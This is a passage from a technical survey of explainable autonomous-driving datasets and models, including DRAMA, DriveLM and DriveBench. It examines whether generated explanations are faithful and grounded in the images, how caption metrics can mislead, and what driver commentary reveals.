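*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) introduced SDD-OIA, a computer-generated counterpart of BDD-OIA with the same actions, reasons and rules. Researchers control what appears in each picture, so they can build unfamiliar scenes and change the rules. The paper uses SDD-OIA to test the ambulance example.

In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model on SDD-OIA's reason labels. Its accuracy on the labels rose from 0% to 37.33% on ordinary test images and to 31.92% on unfamiliar ones. The initial 0% suggests that an image counted as correct only if all 21 labels were right. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning helps a model recognize the reasons but is a poor way to teach it the rules connecting them with actions. They see more promise in leaving the rules to a separate program.

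That still requires labels with the right meaning, and annotating every clip is expensive. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tried using only 126 annotated BDD-OIA images. Their network compares each new image with the average of the annotated examples for a label, which ties the label to something a person has identified. On a handwritten-digit task, this raised DeepProbLog's F1 for the labels from 0.04 to 0.96. On BDD-OIA, F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, with a spread between runs about as large as the score.

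The network at least stopped using the same few combinations of labels for everything, and a measure of this collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35. The baseline F1 of 0.08 is far below the 39.4% and 34% that the earlier papers give for DeepProbLog. The set-ups or the ways F1 was computed must differ, so only scores from the same paper can be usefully compared.

In experiments Xu reports on arithmetic with handwritten digits, all 94 shortcuts that trained models took occurred where the correct product was zero. When one digit is zero, the other doesn't affect the product, so a model can misread it and still answer correctly. Similarly, when a rule requires a stop for a red light or a pedestrian, the presence of either makes the other irrelevant. If the finding carries over to driving, wrong reasons should be most common in clips where several things would each justify a stop. BDD-OIA may contain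 many such clips, because Xu and colleagues chose crowded scenes.

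## DRAMA: naming the risk in clips where a driver braked

DRAMA's annotators had to choose one important object and explain why it was a risk, whereas BDD-OIA's annotators could tick every reason that would justify a stop. DRAMA also marks the chosen object with a box in the image, so researchers can check where a model locates the danger as well as how it describes it.

### From the brake signal to a caption

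Malla and colleagues, working mostly at the Honda Research Institute, recorded 91 hours of video on city roads in Tokyo. They used signals from the car's internal network, which show when the driver brakes, to select 17,785 two-second clips of braking.

The annotators first answered questions about the whole clip, such as whether it contained a risk and what the driver could do about it. If they saw a risk, they described the important object: what it was, which visible features it had, where it was, why it was a risk and how it affected the car with the camera. Their answers went into a caption, which averages 18 words. One caption that Artham and colleagues print begins "There is a black sedan stopped in front of the ego car" and then gives a red traffic light as the reason. ("Ego car" is the field's usual name for the car carrying the camera.)

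The "because" in this caption explains why the sedan stopped. In another, a truck is slowing down because it is yielding to oncoming traffic. A reader can infer that the camera car had to brake too, but the stated reason explains another driver's action. A BDD-X justification is at least about what the camera car's driver did.

### Was there something to brake for?

Drivers brake for hazards, but also for bends, to park, or because they notice they are going too fast. DRAMA's design assumes that the braking had a cause outside the car and that an annotator can identify it from two seconds of video.

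The annotators marked 17,066 clips, or 95.95%, as risky. This seems to support the assumption that the drivers braked in response to a risk, but the wording of the task could also produce such a high share, because someone asked to look for a risk in Tokyo traffic will usually find a car ahead, whether or not the driver was responding to it. The important object was a vehicle in 71.9% of the risky clips, a pedestrian or cyclist in 19.6%, and infrastructure such as a traffic light in 8.5%.

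Researchers could test this by mixing in clips of drivers who did not brake on the same streets. If annotators marked 90% of those as risky too, researchers could learn little about the braking from the label. DRAMA has no such clips. *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (Agarwal, Chen and Dariush, 2026) presents RAID, a later Honda dataset. Each of its 4,691 clips includes a stretch of undisturbed driving and a stretch in which the driver stops or swerves. A model can therefore compare the driver's response with undisturbed driving, though annotators still decided which object caused the response.

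### A caption first, then a box

Malla and colleagues' baseline takes one video frame and an optical-flow image, which shows how each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame. A pretrained network turns these into a grid of 14 by 14 features. A second network writes the caption from the grid, one word at a time, and a third computes the coordinates of the box from the second network's internal states. Training minimizes

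$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\mathcal{L}_b + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\mathcal{L}_c + \log(\sigma_1\sigma_2)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_b$ measures the distance between the predicted and annotated boxes, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is mostly the usual penalty for giving the annotators' words a low probability. The model learns the values of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, which set how much each loss counts. No term measures whether the caption and the box refer to the same object.

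This model does not drive, so the only decision of its own that it could explain is its choice of object. The annotators were describing a street, and their captions do not say why the model chooses one object over another, although Malla and colleagues write that the captions are about "why the system holds its beliefs about future risks".

The researchers compared several versions of the model, scoring each predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box. IoU is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

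| Version | CIDEr | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | – | 0.600 |
| Caption only | 3.583 | – |
| Caption and box, computed separately | 3.678 | 0.533 |
| Box first, then caption | 3.670 | 0.520 |
| Caption first, then box | 3.724 | 0.614 |

Only the last of the three joint versions supports Malla and colleagues' conclusion that the two tasks benefit from being learned together. The other two locate the object worse than the model that writes no text. The caption scores of the three joint versions are within 1.5% of one another, while their box scores range from 0.520 to 0.614. A model can evidently get worse at locating the object with almost no change in its caption score.

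### Good captions, bad boxes

The gap is largest for infrastructure, as the baseline's results by object type show:

| Important object | CIDEr | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 3.717 | 0.737 |
| Pedestrian | 2.360 | 0.286 |
| Cyclist | 1.912 | 0.271 |
| Infrastructure | 6.480 | 0.109 |

Captions about traffic lights and other infrastructure score far above the rest, but the boxes predicted for these objects barely overlap the annotated ones. This is partly because the objects are small, so the same error in position lowers IoU more. If a predicted box has the right size but is 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low, the IoU is 0.82 for a car that fills a square of 200 by 200 pixels, but 0.14 for a traffic light of 20 by 20 pixels. The 14 by 14 grid also makes it hard to place a small box precisely. An average IoU of 0.109 could therefore come from a model that usually places its boxes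 close to the right position.

It could also come from a model that often boxes the wrong object. In one clip that Malla and colleagues show, the annotated object is a red traffic light, but the model puts its box on a vehicle. They attribute this to the model's poor handling of distance. The average does not distinguish infrastructure boxes that are near misses from those on the wrong object. Counting each kind would require recording which object each box falls on and comparing it with the object named in the caption.

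Until someone does this, a matching caption is weak evidence that the model has detected the light. Cars queuing at a junction are a good clue that the light is red, so a model could produce the annotators' caption from the queue alone and draw its bounding box around the last car. The mismatch would be clear to someone who sees both outputs, but not to a passenger who only hears the caption.

*DRAMA-X* (2025), an extension of the benchmark, found a similar gap in general-purpose vision-language models. The models often recognized objects but located them poorly, and mistakes about objects did not lead directly to mistakes about whether the scene was risky.

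### Why the captions score so high

Papers on BDD-X usually multiply CIDEr by 100, but Malla and colleagues do not. Multiplied the same way, their DRAMA baseline scores 372.4, compared with 102.6 for ADAPT's reasons on BDD-X. *H-MBA* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports unmultiplied scores for both datasets, and even ADAPT's action descriptions, which are easier to match than its reasons, score only 2.475 on that scale.

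This does not make DRAMA's baseline better at explaining. The annotators answered the same questions about every clip, so their captions follow a pattern, and most of each caption describes the object rather than giving a reason. In the caption about the black sedan, 12 of the 18 words come before "because". A model that reproduced that caption but ended it with "because of traffic congestion ahead" would get the reason wrong and still have a BLEU-4 score of 0.77, above the baseline's average of 0.547.

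The vocabulary is also small. The descriptions contain about 307,000 words but only 992 different ones, and those about infrastructure use just 268. If Malla and colleagues computed CIDEr's rarity weights over all the captions, a stock sentence about a traffic light would score higher both because it closely resembles other sentences about traffic lights and because its phrases are less common in the other captions.

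A caption can also score lower because it contains more information than the reference. For one clip, the baseline's caption gave a green traffic light as the reason. The annotator had given no such reason, but Malla and colleagues judged the baseline's reasoning to be good.

### Five opinions about one pedestrian

DRAMA has one important object and one caption for each risky clip, so it can't show whether another annotator would have chosen differently. In *Rank2Tell*, Sachdeva, Agarwal and colleagues had five people of different ages and driving experience annotate each of 116 clips filmed at intersections. The annotators could mark several objects, rate each one's importance as high, medium or low, and explain the rating in a sentence.

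Sachdeva and colleagues object that DRAMA's annotators had to watch the whole clip, because a driver does not know what will happen next. They tried to put their own annotators closer to the driver's position by showing them the car's speed and intended direction, but only the previous four seconds of video. They also chose their clips by hand, which they consider more accurate than filtering by the brake signal.

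In one scene, the car is about to turn right while a pedestrian is on the crossing. Four annotators considered the pedestrian important and gave nearly the same reason, but the fifth rated the pedestrian as having no importance. The table groups objects by their most common rating and gives the share of each group on which annotators agreed.

| Most common rating | All five agreed | At least three agreed |
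|---|---|---|
| Not important | 86.23% | 98.61% |
| Low | 0.65% | 61.65% |
| Medium | 6.03% | 66.21% |
| High | 28.35% | 88.23% |

The annotators agreed well on what to ignore and fairly well on what matters most, though all five gave the same rating to little more than a quarter of the objects in the "high" group. Sachdeva and colleagues report an overall agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. This figure is probably high largely because it includes the objects that nobody considered important.

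DRAMA then combines the five annotators' opinions into one label. If only two of them consider an object important, the label is based on those two ratings. This is a sensible precaution against overlooking a danger, but it means an object's ground-truth importance can be a minority view.

If people would disagree about DRAMA's clips in the same way, some of the baseline's errors are reasonable choices of a different object. In one failure, the annotated object was heading towards the car, but the model chose a closer object that Malla and colleagues accept was also a risk. Adding annotators would not settle what the driver responded to, because they could all agree on a pedestrian the driver never noticed.

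### Results in 2025 and 2026

Several newer models use DRAMA, some with modified captions, so their text scores are not directly comparable. The table reports all CIDEr scores on the BDD-X scale.

| Model | Reference text | CIDEr | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2023 | Original captions | 372.4 | 61.4% |
| H-MBA, 2025 | Original captions | 322.7 | 66.9% |
| DriveBLIP2, 2025 | Shortened captions | 215 | – |
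| DriveSafe, 2026 | DRAMA captions | 327 | 59.8% |
| UniDrive, 2026 | Extended captions | 277.5 | 61.2% |

*DriveBLIP2* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reduced each caption to the object's name, action and position, so its model's "explanations" no longer need to contain a reason. One component scores the objects in the scene by importance, and the resulting map guides the text generator. This guidance raised CIDEr from 154 to 215, and using the annotators' choice of object instead raised it to 216. Yet the component ranked the annotated object first in only 47.0% of cases and in the top three in 63.2%. The map can cover a group of objects, which may explain part of this discrepancy, but CIDEr barely reflects whether the model has picked out the right object.

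Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *UniDrive* that the text does not depend on the box. When they removed the model's box output, the location score fell to zero, but CIDEr only fell from 277.5 to 276.1. They also describe two failures in which the model chose a plausible object other than the annotated one, in one case a pedestrian on the pavement instead of a car stopped at the roadside. They conclude that future datasets should include several candidate risks and report how far annotators agree.

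Both of the 2026 models in the table were also evaluated on something other than text and boxes. Artham and colleagues' DriveSafe also suggests what the driver should do. It generates keywords for the risk, and these determine the suggestion, because a fixed table converts them into one of eight options. For example, "stopped vehicle" becomes "stop". The fine-tuned model's suggestions were right 52.85% of the time, compared with 13% to 19% for general-purpose models. However, about 60% of the keywords in the published table lead to "stop". If the clips follow the same distribution, always answering "stop" would be right more often than the fine-tuned model.

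Gao and colleagues asked 25 licensed drivers to compare UniDrive's explanations for 30 scenes with those of Video-LLaMA, a general-purpose video model. The drivers chose UniDrive's 76.8% of the time when judging accuracy and 82.0% of the time when asked which AI they would trust more in their own car. This is good evidence that the explanations are plausible, though neither model was driving.

In *CoRE*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) come closer to measuring what a model depends on. They trained a network to predict whether a clip was risky, then altered one object at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. They trained a second network to estimate these effects from the unaltered video. The objects it selected matched the annotators' boxes with a mean IoU of 67.49%, higher than the 2023 baseline, although it was trained without annotated boxes.

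This suggests that the objects that affect the network's risk prediction are often the ones people pick. Some of the gain may come from the object tracker, which supplies ready-made boxes to choose from. Few clips were marked as safe, so the network had little to contrast the risky ones with. Hamid and colleagues also caution that an object's effect on the prediction does not prove that it caused the physical risk. Their model writes no captions, so the experiment did not test whether a caption would name the object that changed the prediction.

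## DriveLM: chains of questions and answers that feed the driving decision

DRAMA's baseline describes a danger but does not decide how to respond. The model that Sima and colleagues trained on DriveLM does both. Its answers come before the driving decision, so they could help cause it. One way to test this is to remove or change the answers and see whether the driving changes. Sima and colleagues ran some experiments of this kind.

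### From a question about one object to a path

Each question and its answer form a node in a graph. An arrow from one node to another means the first answer should help answer the second question. Most arrows lead from one stage of driving to the next: perception (what is there), prediction (what it may do), planning (what the car could safely do), behaviour (what the car will do, in words) and motion (the path it will take). Other arrows connect objects, because the right response to a sedan may depend on a pedestrian.

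The table follows one object, seen by the front camera, through all five stages. The first five answers come from samples published by Sima and colleagues. The last two use made-up values to complete the example.

| Stage | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the object's moving status? | Going ahead |
| Prediction | What is its future state? | Keep going straight |
| Prediction | Would it be in the car's direction of travel? | Yes |
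| Planning | What could the car do based on this object, and why? | Decelerate gradually without braking, to keep a safe distance |
| Planning | What could lead to a collision with it? | Accelerate and go straight |
| Behaviour | How will the car behave? | Going straight, driving slowly |
| Motion | What path will it take? | (0, 2.4), (0, 4.6), (0, 6.6) |

DriveLM-Agent is a fine-tuned version of BLIP-2, a general-purpose vision-language model. It receives the front camera's image and one question at a time. For later questions, the software adds earlier questions and answers to the prompt as context, so the prompt for the behaviour question can include all the perception, prediction and planning answers. A separately fine-tuned copy of the model then turns the image and the answer to the behaviour question into a path, given as sideways and forward distances from the car.

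The planning answer in the table contains a driving explanation, "to keep a safe distance". This explanation can affect the path only through the behaviour sentence, which combines one of five speeds with one of five steering directions. The last two stages also receive the image, so the model could ignore the text at either stage and rely on the image instead.

Sima and colleagues calculate the dataset's behaviour labels from the path the car went on to take, not from the planning answers. They average the distance between the path's points and sort the result into speed and steering classes. One sample answer lists both slowing down gradually and keeping the same speed as safe actions, while the label records only what the driver did, so even a perfect set of answers may not determine the behaviour.

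### An annotator's answers and a program's log

For DriveLM-nuScenes, Sima and colleagues hired annotators with driving experience, who watched each whole clip, picked out frames in which something was about to change, and marked the objects that mattered for driving. They then answered questions from templates that five experts had designed. Most questions offered a list of options, with space for a different answer, and annotators could skip questions that did not fit the scene. Software filled in some of the perception answers from existing nuScenes labels. Inspectors checked a tenth of each batch and returned the whole batch if they found too many errors.

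Most of the template questions are about what the car could safely do, what would cause a collision and which objects deserve attention first. None are about why the recorded driver acted as she did. In this respect the answers resemble BDD-OIA's labels, which describe the options open to a driver. Some of the reasons resemble the permissive ones in BDD-X. In one sample answer, another road user keeps going at the same speed because "there is no safety issue".

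The driver in DriveLM-CARLA is PDM-Lite, a program that Sima and colleagues wrote for the simulator. It reads the exact positions of vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and stop signs from the simulator's data. It calculates a target speed for each one that requires caution on its route and adopts the lowest. It also simulates the next two seconds and sets the target to zero if it would otherwise hit certain vehicles.

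This lets us say exactly why the program slows down. Suppose that at a junction the red light alone would give a target of 3 metres per second, and the stopped car ahead would give 1. The program adopts 1. Deleting the light from the simulation leaves the target at 1, but deleting the car raises it to 3, so the car determined the speed.

Sima and colleagues save the rules that the program triggers and pick out frames where its decision changes, for example from accelerating to braking. They then use hand-written sentence patterns to turn the saved data into questions and answers. The text can therefore record the real cause of the program's decision, which no other dataset discussed so far does.

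A network trained on this text still learns to give the causes of PDM-Lite's actions rather than its own. It is trained to mention the car when the log lists the car, and to slow down when PDM-Lite slowed down. It could learn to mention the car in response to the car but slow down in response to a red light, and it would do well on both tasks wherever the car and the light appear together. It can also respond to things that never affected PDM-Lite, such as the weather. PDM-Lite ignores the weather because it does not use the camera, but a network that works from images might brake because of glare on a wet road. None of the dataset's questions concern the weather, so the network would have no example of an answer that gives this reason.

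In one of the paper's examples, DriveLM-Agent is at a junction with a stop sign and a motorcycle waiting ahead, and it gives the motorcycle as the main reason to stop. Sima and colleagues take this to imply that the model can prioritize moving obstacles over traffic signs. But the model may only have learned which of the two usually appears in the program's log. Finding out would require removing the motorcycle from the image and checking whether the model still stopped. EDCT-Bench, a later benchmark, contains DriveLM scenes edited in this way.

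### Driving with and without the answers

Sima and colleagues compared three versions of DriveLM-Agent that differ in which answers the behaviour stage receives: none, only the planning answers (the "chain" version), or the answers from all three earlier stages (the "graph" version). They tested the models on DriveLM-nuScenes and, without further training, on 1,000 frames from Waymo's driving dataset, which uses different cameras. A behaviour counts as correct only if both the speed and the steering match the label. The path error is the average distance between the predicted and recorded positions.

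| Answers given to the behaviour stage | Behaviour correct, nuScenes | Path error, nuScenes | Behaviour correct, Waymo | Path error, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.45% | 1.39 m | 35.70% | 2.76 m |
| Chain (planning only) | 50.43% | 2.07 m | 34.62% | 2.85 m |
| Graph (all three stages) | 57.49% | 1.74 m | 39.73% | 2.63 m |

On nuScenes, the model drives best without the answers, scoring 61.45%. In a separate comparison of nine sets of questions, the best set scored 58.95%. Sima and colleagues found that adding prediction and planning answers worked better than using perception answers alone, and concluded that those two stages help the driving decision most.

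The results do suggest that the answers affect the behaviour. If the behaviour stage ignored them, adding the planning answers should not have lowered the score by 11 points. The score probably fell because the behaviour stage learned to rely on the dataset's correct answers, which are in its context during training. In use, the context contains the model's own answers instead, including its mistakes.

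On Waymo, the graph version does best, and Sima and colleagues conclude that the graph helps the model generalize to unfamiliar cameras. This is plausible, since "a pedestrian is crossing" means the same thing even when the pixels differ between cameras. The four-point gain in behaviour is a little under two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent samples. The gain in speed accuracy, from 43.90% to 54.29%, is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

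It is less clear that the stated reasons contribute to this gain. When the behaviour stage received only the prediction answers, it scored 39.52%, almost as much as with the full graph. With only the planning answers, which give the action and the reason for it, it scored slightly below the version with no answers. Descriptions of what other road users will do seem to help the model, but they can be useful input without being the reason for its decision.

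The behaviour sentence also improves path prediction more on some datasets than on others. On Waymo, a version that predicts the path directly from the image has an error of 2.78 metres. Giving it the correct behaviour sentence reduces this only to 2.41 metres, so much of the error does not come from the text. On nuScenes, adding a predicted behaviour sentence cut the error from 2.63 to 1.39 metres, so the sentence probably mattered a good deal.

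Earlier answers also have little effect on later ones. DriveLM-Agent's nuScenes answers averaged a GPT score of 71.39 out of 100 without context, 72.51 with its own earlier answers and 72.94 with the correct earlier answers. Sima and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the logical links in the dataset may be too weak. They also acknowledge in an appendix that question-answering performance had little effect on behaviour and motion.

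### A question about pedestrians

An experiment in the simulator gives the clearest evidence that the text can control the decision. DriveLM-CARLA's training frames contain no pedestrians. Sima and colleagues built a test set in which a pedestrian is crossing a straight road and the correct behaviour is always to stop. They then added two questions: whether there is a pedestrian in the scene and, if so, what the car should do. The behaviour stage received the second answer along with its usual context.

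| Questions asked | Behaviour correct, with the model's own answers | Behaviour correct, with the right answers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Usual questions | 4.59% | 20.92% |
| Usual questions and pedestrian questions | 27.04% | 92.35% |

When the correct answers are supplied as extra text, a model that usually fails to stop nearly always stops. The images are the same, so the text must have caused the change. But that text is an instruction to the car, so the result shows that the behaviour stage can follow an instruction, not that it responds to a pedestrian mentioned as a fact about the scene.

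When the model uses its own answers, it still fails in almost three quarters of the frames. Sima and colleagues attribute this mainly to undetected pedestrians. They also show a frame in which the model's answers mention the pedestrian but the model does not stop. An engineer reading only the answers would think that the car had detected the pedestrian and would respond.

### Answers that survive a black image

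Xie and colleagues examined how much DriveLM's answers depend on the camera. They first found that about 78.6% of the dataset's behaviour answers are "going straight". If the share is similar in the frames used for the context experiment, a program that always predicted "straight" would have a higher steering accuracy than the chain version (75.34%). It would score about two points below the graph version (80.63%) and about six below the version without answers (84.73%).

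The DriveBench benchmark uses 200 frames from DriveLM's training set, chosen to make the common answers less dominant. It tests 12 vision-language models, mostly from 2024, on clear images, 15 kinds of degraded image and completely black images. An older GPT model scored the answers from 0 to 100 using detailed criteria. The DriveLM model tested here is a fine-tuned LLaMA-Adapter-V2, not the BLIP-2 model from the context experiment.

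| Type of question | Number | DriveLM model, clear image | DriveLM model, black image | GPT-4o, clear image | GPT-4o, black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 400 | 16.85 | 8.75 | 35.37 | 36.48 |
| Prediction | 61 | 44.33 | 4.70 | 51.30 | 49.05 |
| Planning | 600 | 68.71 | 65.24 | 75.75 | 73.21 |
| Behaviour | 200 | 42.78 | 27.83 | 45.40 | 50.03 |

The DriveLM model's planning score falls by only 3.5 points when the image is black. As with LingoQA's questions, many planning questions have a usual answer. Sudden acceleration can lead to a collision with almost anything ahead, and slowing down is nearly always safe. The questions also help by giving the camera and the object's coordinates in the image. Xie and colleagues found that models could use these coordinates to guess whether an object was turning.

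The prediction score, by contrast, falls by nearly 40 points to 4.70. These questions ask which objects the car should notice first, second and third, what each is doing and how the car should respond, so a stock phrase is less likely to fit. Since the scoring criteria include points for clear and grammatical writing, a score this low probably means that the model often gave no usable answer. There are only 61 such questions, but the fall is too large to dismiss. Whether the DriveLM model uses images therefore depends on the question.

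GPT-4o's scores barely change in any category, and two of them rise. The scoring partly explains this. On the multiple-choice behaviour questions, GPT-4o chose the right option 25.5% of the time with the images and 24.0% without them, while guessing would give 25%. Much of its score of 45 to 50 on the same questions must come from its explanations, which can earn up to half of the points under the criteria shown for multiple-choice answers.

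Qwen2-VL, a model from Alibaba, received 75 points for a perception answer both with the real image and with a black one. Given the black image, it explained that the object showed "no visible indicators of turning or stopping", and the judge accepted this as an observation about traffic even though nothing was visible.

A high average score with black images doesn't prove that the answers stayed the same, because different answers can score equally well. Comparing the answers to each question across the two conditions would show how much of the text depends on the image. The frames also come from DriveLM's training set, so the fine-tuned model may have already learned the answers to some of the questions.

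### A familiar template earns points

Fine-tuning on DriveLM teaches a model the form of the answers, which greatly raises its word-overlap scores. On the prediction questions, the DriveLM model had a far higher ROUGE-L score than any other model, but a lower GPT score than GPT-4o and the largest Qwen2-VL. Its advantage in BLEU was similarly misleading. Xie and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from fine-tuning comes from the answer template.

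This can happen with DriveLM's lists of important objects. Suppose the reference is "there is a black SUV to the back of the ego vehicle" and a model writes "there is a white sedan to the front of the ego vehicle". The car's colour, type and position are all wrong, but nine of the twelve words match in order, so the sentence scores 75% on ROUGE-L.

When Xie and colleagues blacked out some of the camera views in one scene, the DriveLM model's answer in this format included a red light ahead, which the reference answer did not mention. They call such answers hallucinated because the objects are not visible in the images provided. A model that has learned to complete lists of important objects can add a red light because such lists often contain one.

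### An answer can depend on the image and still be unfaithful

Visual grounding is separate from faithfulness. An answer is visually grounded if it depends on what is in the image, even if it doesn't name the cause of the model's decision. Blacking out the image tests only for grounding. Controller A from the earlier example brakes only for stopped cars, but its text generator gives the red light as the reason. With a black image, the generator would presumably stop mentioning the light, so it would pass the test even though its original explanation was wrong about why the car stopped.

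A faithful explanation can also have nothing to do with the image. If a model keeps its speed because its speed input was steady, then "because the car was already travelling at this speed" is a faithful explanation, and blacking out the camera would change neither the decision nor the explanation. The explanation would help an engineer discover this worrying behaviour.

A black image can still expose one kind of unfaithful explanation. If a model gives a red light as its reason for stopping when the image is black, no red light in the image can have caused the stop. Researchers need to record the decision along with the text to draw that conclusion. DriveBench asks models to predict the car's speed and steering in words, but not to produce a path.

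*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) fine-tuned vision-language models on nuPlan, another driving dataset, and found that their plans relied mostly on text describing the car's current state and recent motion. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed this text, while the models' written reasoning mattered much less. DriveLM-Agent does not receive the car's recent motion, because Sima and colleagues were concerned that it would make the open-loop scores overstate how well the model drives. This removes one shortcut, though the image may contain others.

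### Newer models on the same questions

Most of the results above come from models that are about two years old or older. In the 2025 RoboSense Challenge, teams answered questions based on DriveBench about images that were often blurred, obscured or otherwise damaged. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team scored 61.0 overall, compared with 43.5 for the baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But on multiple-choice perception questions in the final round, the winner scored much lower than the baseline, 53.06 against 78.60. The published leaderboard has no results for black images, so we can't tell from the gains how much the winning systems depended on the camera.

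The challenge entry *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger version of the same Qwen model a written list of the objects in the scene, with their types, distances and movements, and instructs it to rely on this list. The list comes from nuScenes' annotations. The system answered 67.37% of the questions correctly in the final round, though someone could use the same list without seeing the images. Using the list is a sensible way to win a challenge, but a car on the road would have to produce it itself.

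In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on other sets of driving questions, using images with added glare, fog, blur or obstructions, and found mixed results. On questions from French driving theory tests, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy stayed between 53.8% and 56.4% in all conditions. On questions about objects in nuScenes scenes, glare reduced its accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%. DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving, did slightly better on the nuScenes questions with every type of damaged image than with clear images. Mammen and colleagues conclude that the models still use damaged images to some extent, but that stable accuracy does not show that an answer is based on visual evidence.

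*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which covers spatial questions in general rather than DriveLM, found similarly uneven results from removing the images altogether. Accuracy barely changed on some tasks and fell by up to 60 percentage points on others. Gemma4-31B got every question right without images on a multiple-choice test whose layout revealed the answers.

There is also evidence that training can make a planner depend on its camera. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026) measured how strongly the paths predicted by three vision-language models depended on the image. Before fine-tuning, the measure was within 1% of zero for every model on both datasets, one of which was nuScenes. After fine-tuning, it was at least 172%. So the weak grounding that Xie and colleagues found in 2024 models need not be permanent, though better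 grounding alone would not make the explanations faithful.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) presents a driving model based on Alibaba's Qwen and trained on DriveLM and 23 other public datasets, including DRAMA and the DriveGPT4 data. The developers had a language model rewrite the questions and answers in a common format, then discarded the 44% of samples whose rewritten answers no longer agreed with the originals. For evaluation, they avoided benchmarks scored by text similarity, which they say measures how well a model fits the training data. They also say that many reference answers in existing driving benchmarks cannot be inferred from the images. A model trained to reproduce such answers learns to state guesses as if the images supported them.

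DriveLM's format has also appeared in an answer to a question that didn't call for it. In one of the paper's comparisons, Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, had to choose the car's lane from a list of options. It answered with a DriveLM-style object tag, which was not on the list.

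## Changing who writes the reason, and under what rules

Most of the explanations discussed so far come from people who watched a recording of someone else's drive, or from language models working from what those people wrote. Researchers have tried to get better explanations in two ways. Some record drivers explaining their own actions as they drive. Others still rely on onlookers but restrict what they may count as a cause.

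### Asking the driver during the drive

In commentary driving, a driver says aloud what she notices and what she is doing about it. The Sense–Assess–eXplain project (SAX) recorded 9.5 hours of such commentary on London roads, along with camera images, GPS positions and signals from the car's internal network. Kühn and colleagues took a dataset of 491 sequences from it, most of them about three seconds long, which amounts to roughly 25 minutes of driving.

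Annotators who knew the UK road rules marked items visible in the images, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light, and recorded each one's type, action and position. They used both the driver's commentary and their own view of the scene to judge how much each item had influenced the driver. The influential items, rather than the driver's own words, then went into a standard sentence, such as "Car is stopping because pedestrian is crossing on ego's lane".

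If a driver approaching a red light says "brake lights ahead, easing off", an annotator who would otherwise have named the light has good grounds for naming the car ahead. The driver's commentary can also reveal things the camera misses, such as a cyclist in the mirror or a planned turn, and the driver gives it before anyone knows how the clip will end. Commentary does give insight into the driver's real decision-making, as Kühn and colleagues write, but annotators still supply much of the causal link. If the driver mentions a pedestrian and a van and then slows down, an annotator decides which one to give as the reason.

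The sentence format also leaves out much of what a driver might say. The whole dataset uses 34 different words, compared with 1,668 in BDD-X's training explanations. A sentence built around a visible object has no obvious place for the driver's planned route.

A model based on Kim and colleagues' 2018 design scored 41.11 BLEU for explanations on SAX, compared with 0.33 on BDD-X. Kühn and colleagues attribute this to SAX's uniform sentences, and suggest that the live commentary may also have made the reasons more realistic and so easier to learn. The uniform sentences are probably the main cause. On BDD-X, Kühn and colleagues raised the explanation score from 0.33 to 2.53 by having the generator predict each word's part of speech and penalizing misused markers such as the one that ends a sentence. Neither change added any information about why a driver braked. Even on SAX, none of the generated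 explanations they inspected was perfect.

Wayve also used drivers' speech, training LINGO-1 on data from expert drivers "commentating as they drive". The model, announced in September 2023, comments on driving and answers questions about it. Wayve presented it as a way to make its driving system easier to interpret, although the drivers had been explaining their own driving, not the system's.

The Decoder, a technology news site, compared LINGO-1's output to a driver thinking aloud or an instructor supporting a learner's attention. A driver thinking aloud says what is on her mind, while an instructor points out what a learner should notice, whether or not it affected the driving. Expert drivers who know their words will train a model may do some of both.

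### What drivers know about their own reasons

Recording the driver's account helps only if she knows why she acted. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices, and that they explain their responses using general ideas about what usually causes them.

In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

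Nisbett and Wilson also asked observers what would influence someone in the same situation, and the observers' answers were similar to the participants' own reports. If participants had been drawing on private knowledge of their own thinking, their reports should have differed from an outsider's guess. By this argument, a driver who says she slowed down for a red light may be making the same inference as a BDD-X annotator.

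Nisbett and Wilson still expected people to explain their own behavior accurately when the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible. A red light meets both conditions, so a driver is probably right about why she made most of her stops at lights, but an onlooker would be too. Her account is less reliable about influences that few people would think of, such as the speed of surrounding traffic, which she may match without noticing. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know more than observers do about what they were attending to and what they planned to do. Commentary is therefore most useful for showing what the driver had noticed and where she meant to go.

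*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the comparison with observers is confounded. For example, if a driver and an onlooker both say the driver stopped because of the red light, the driver may be guessing as the onlooker does, or the light may really have caused the stop and both may have recognized it. The paper also argues that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up after accounting for participants responding to what they think the experimenter wants.

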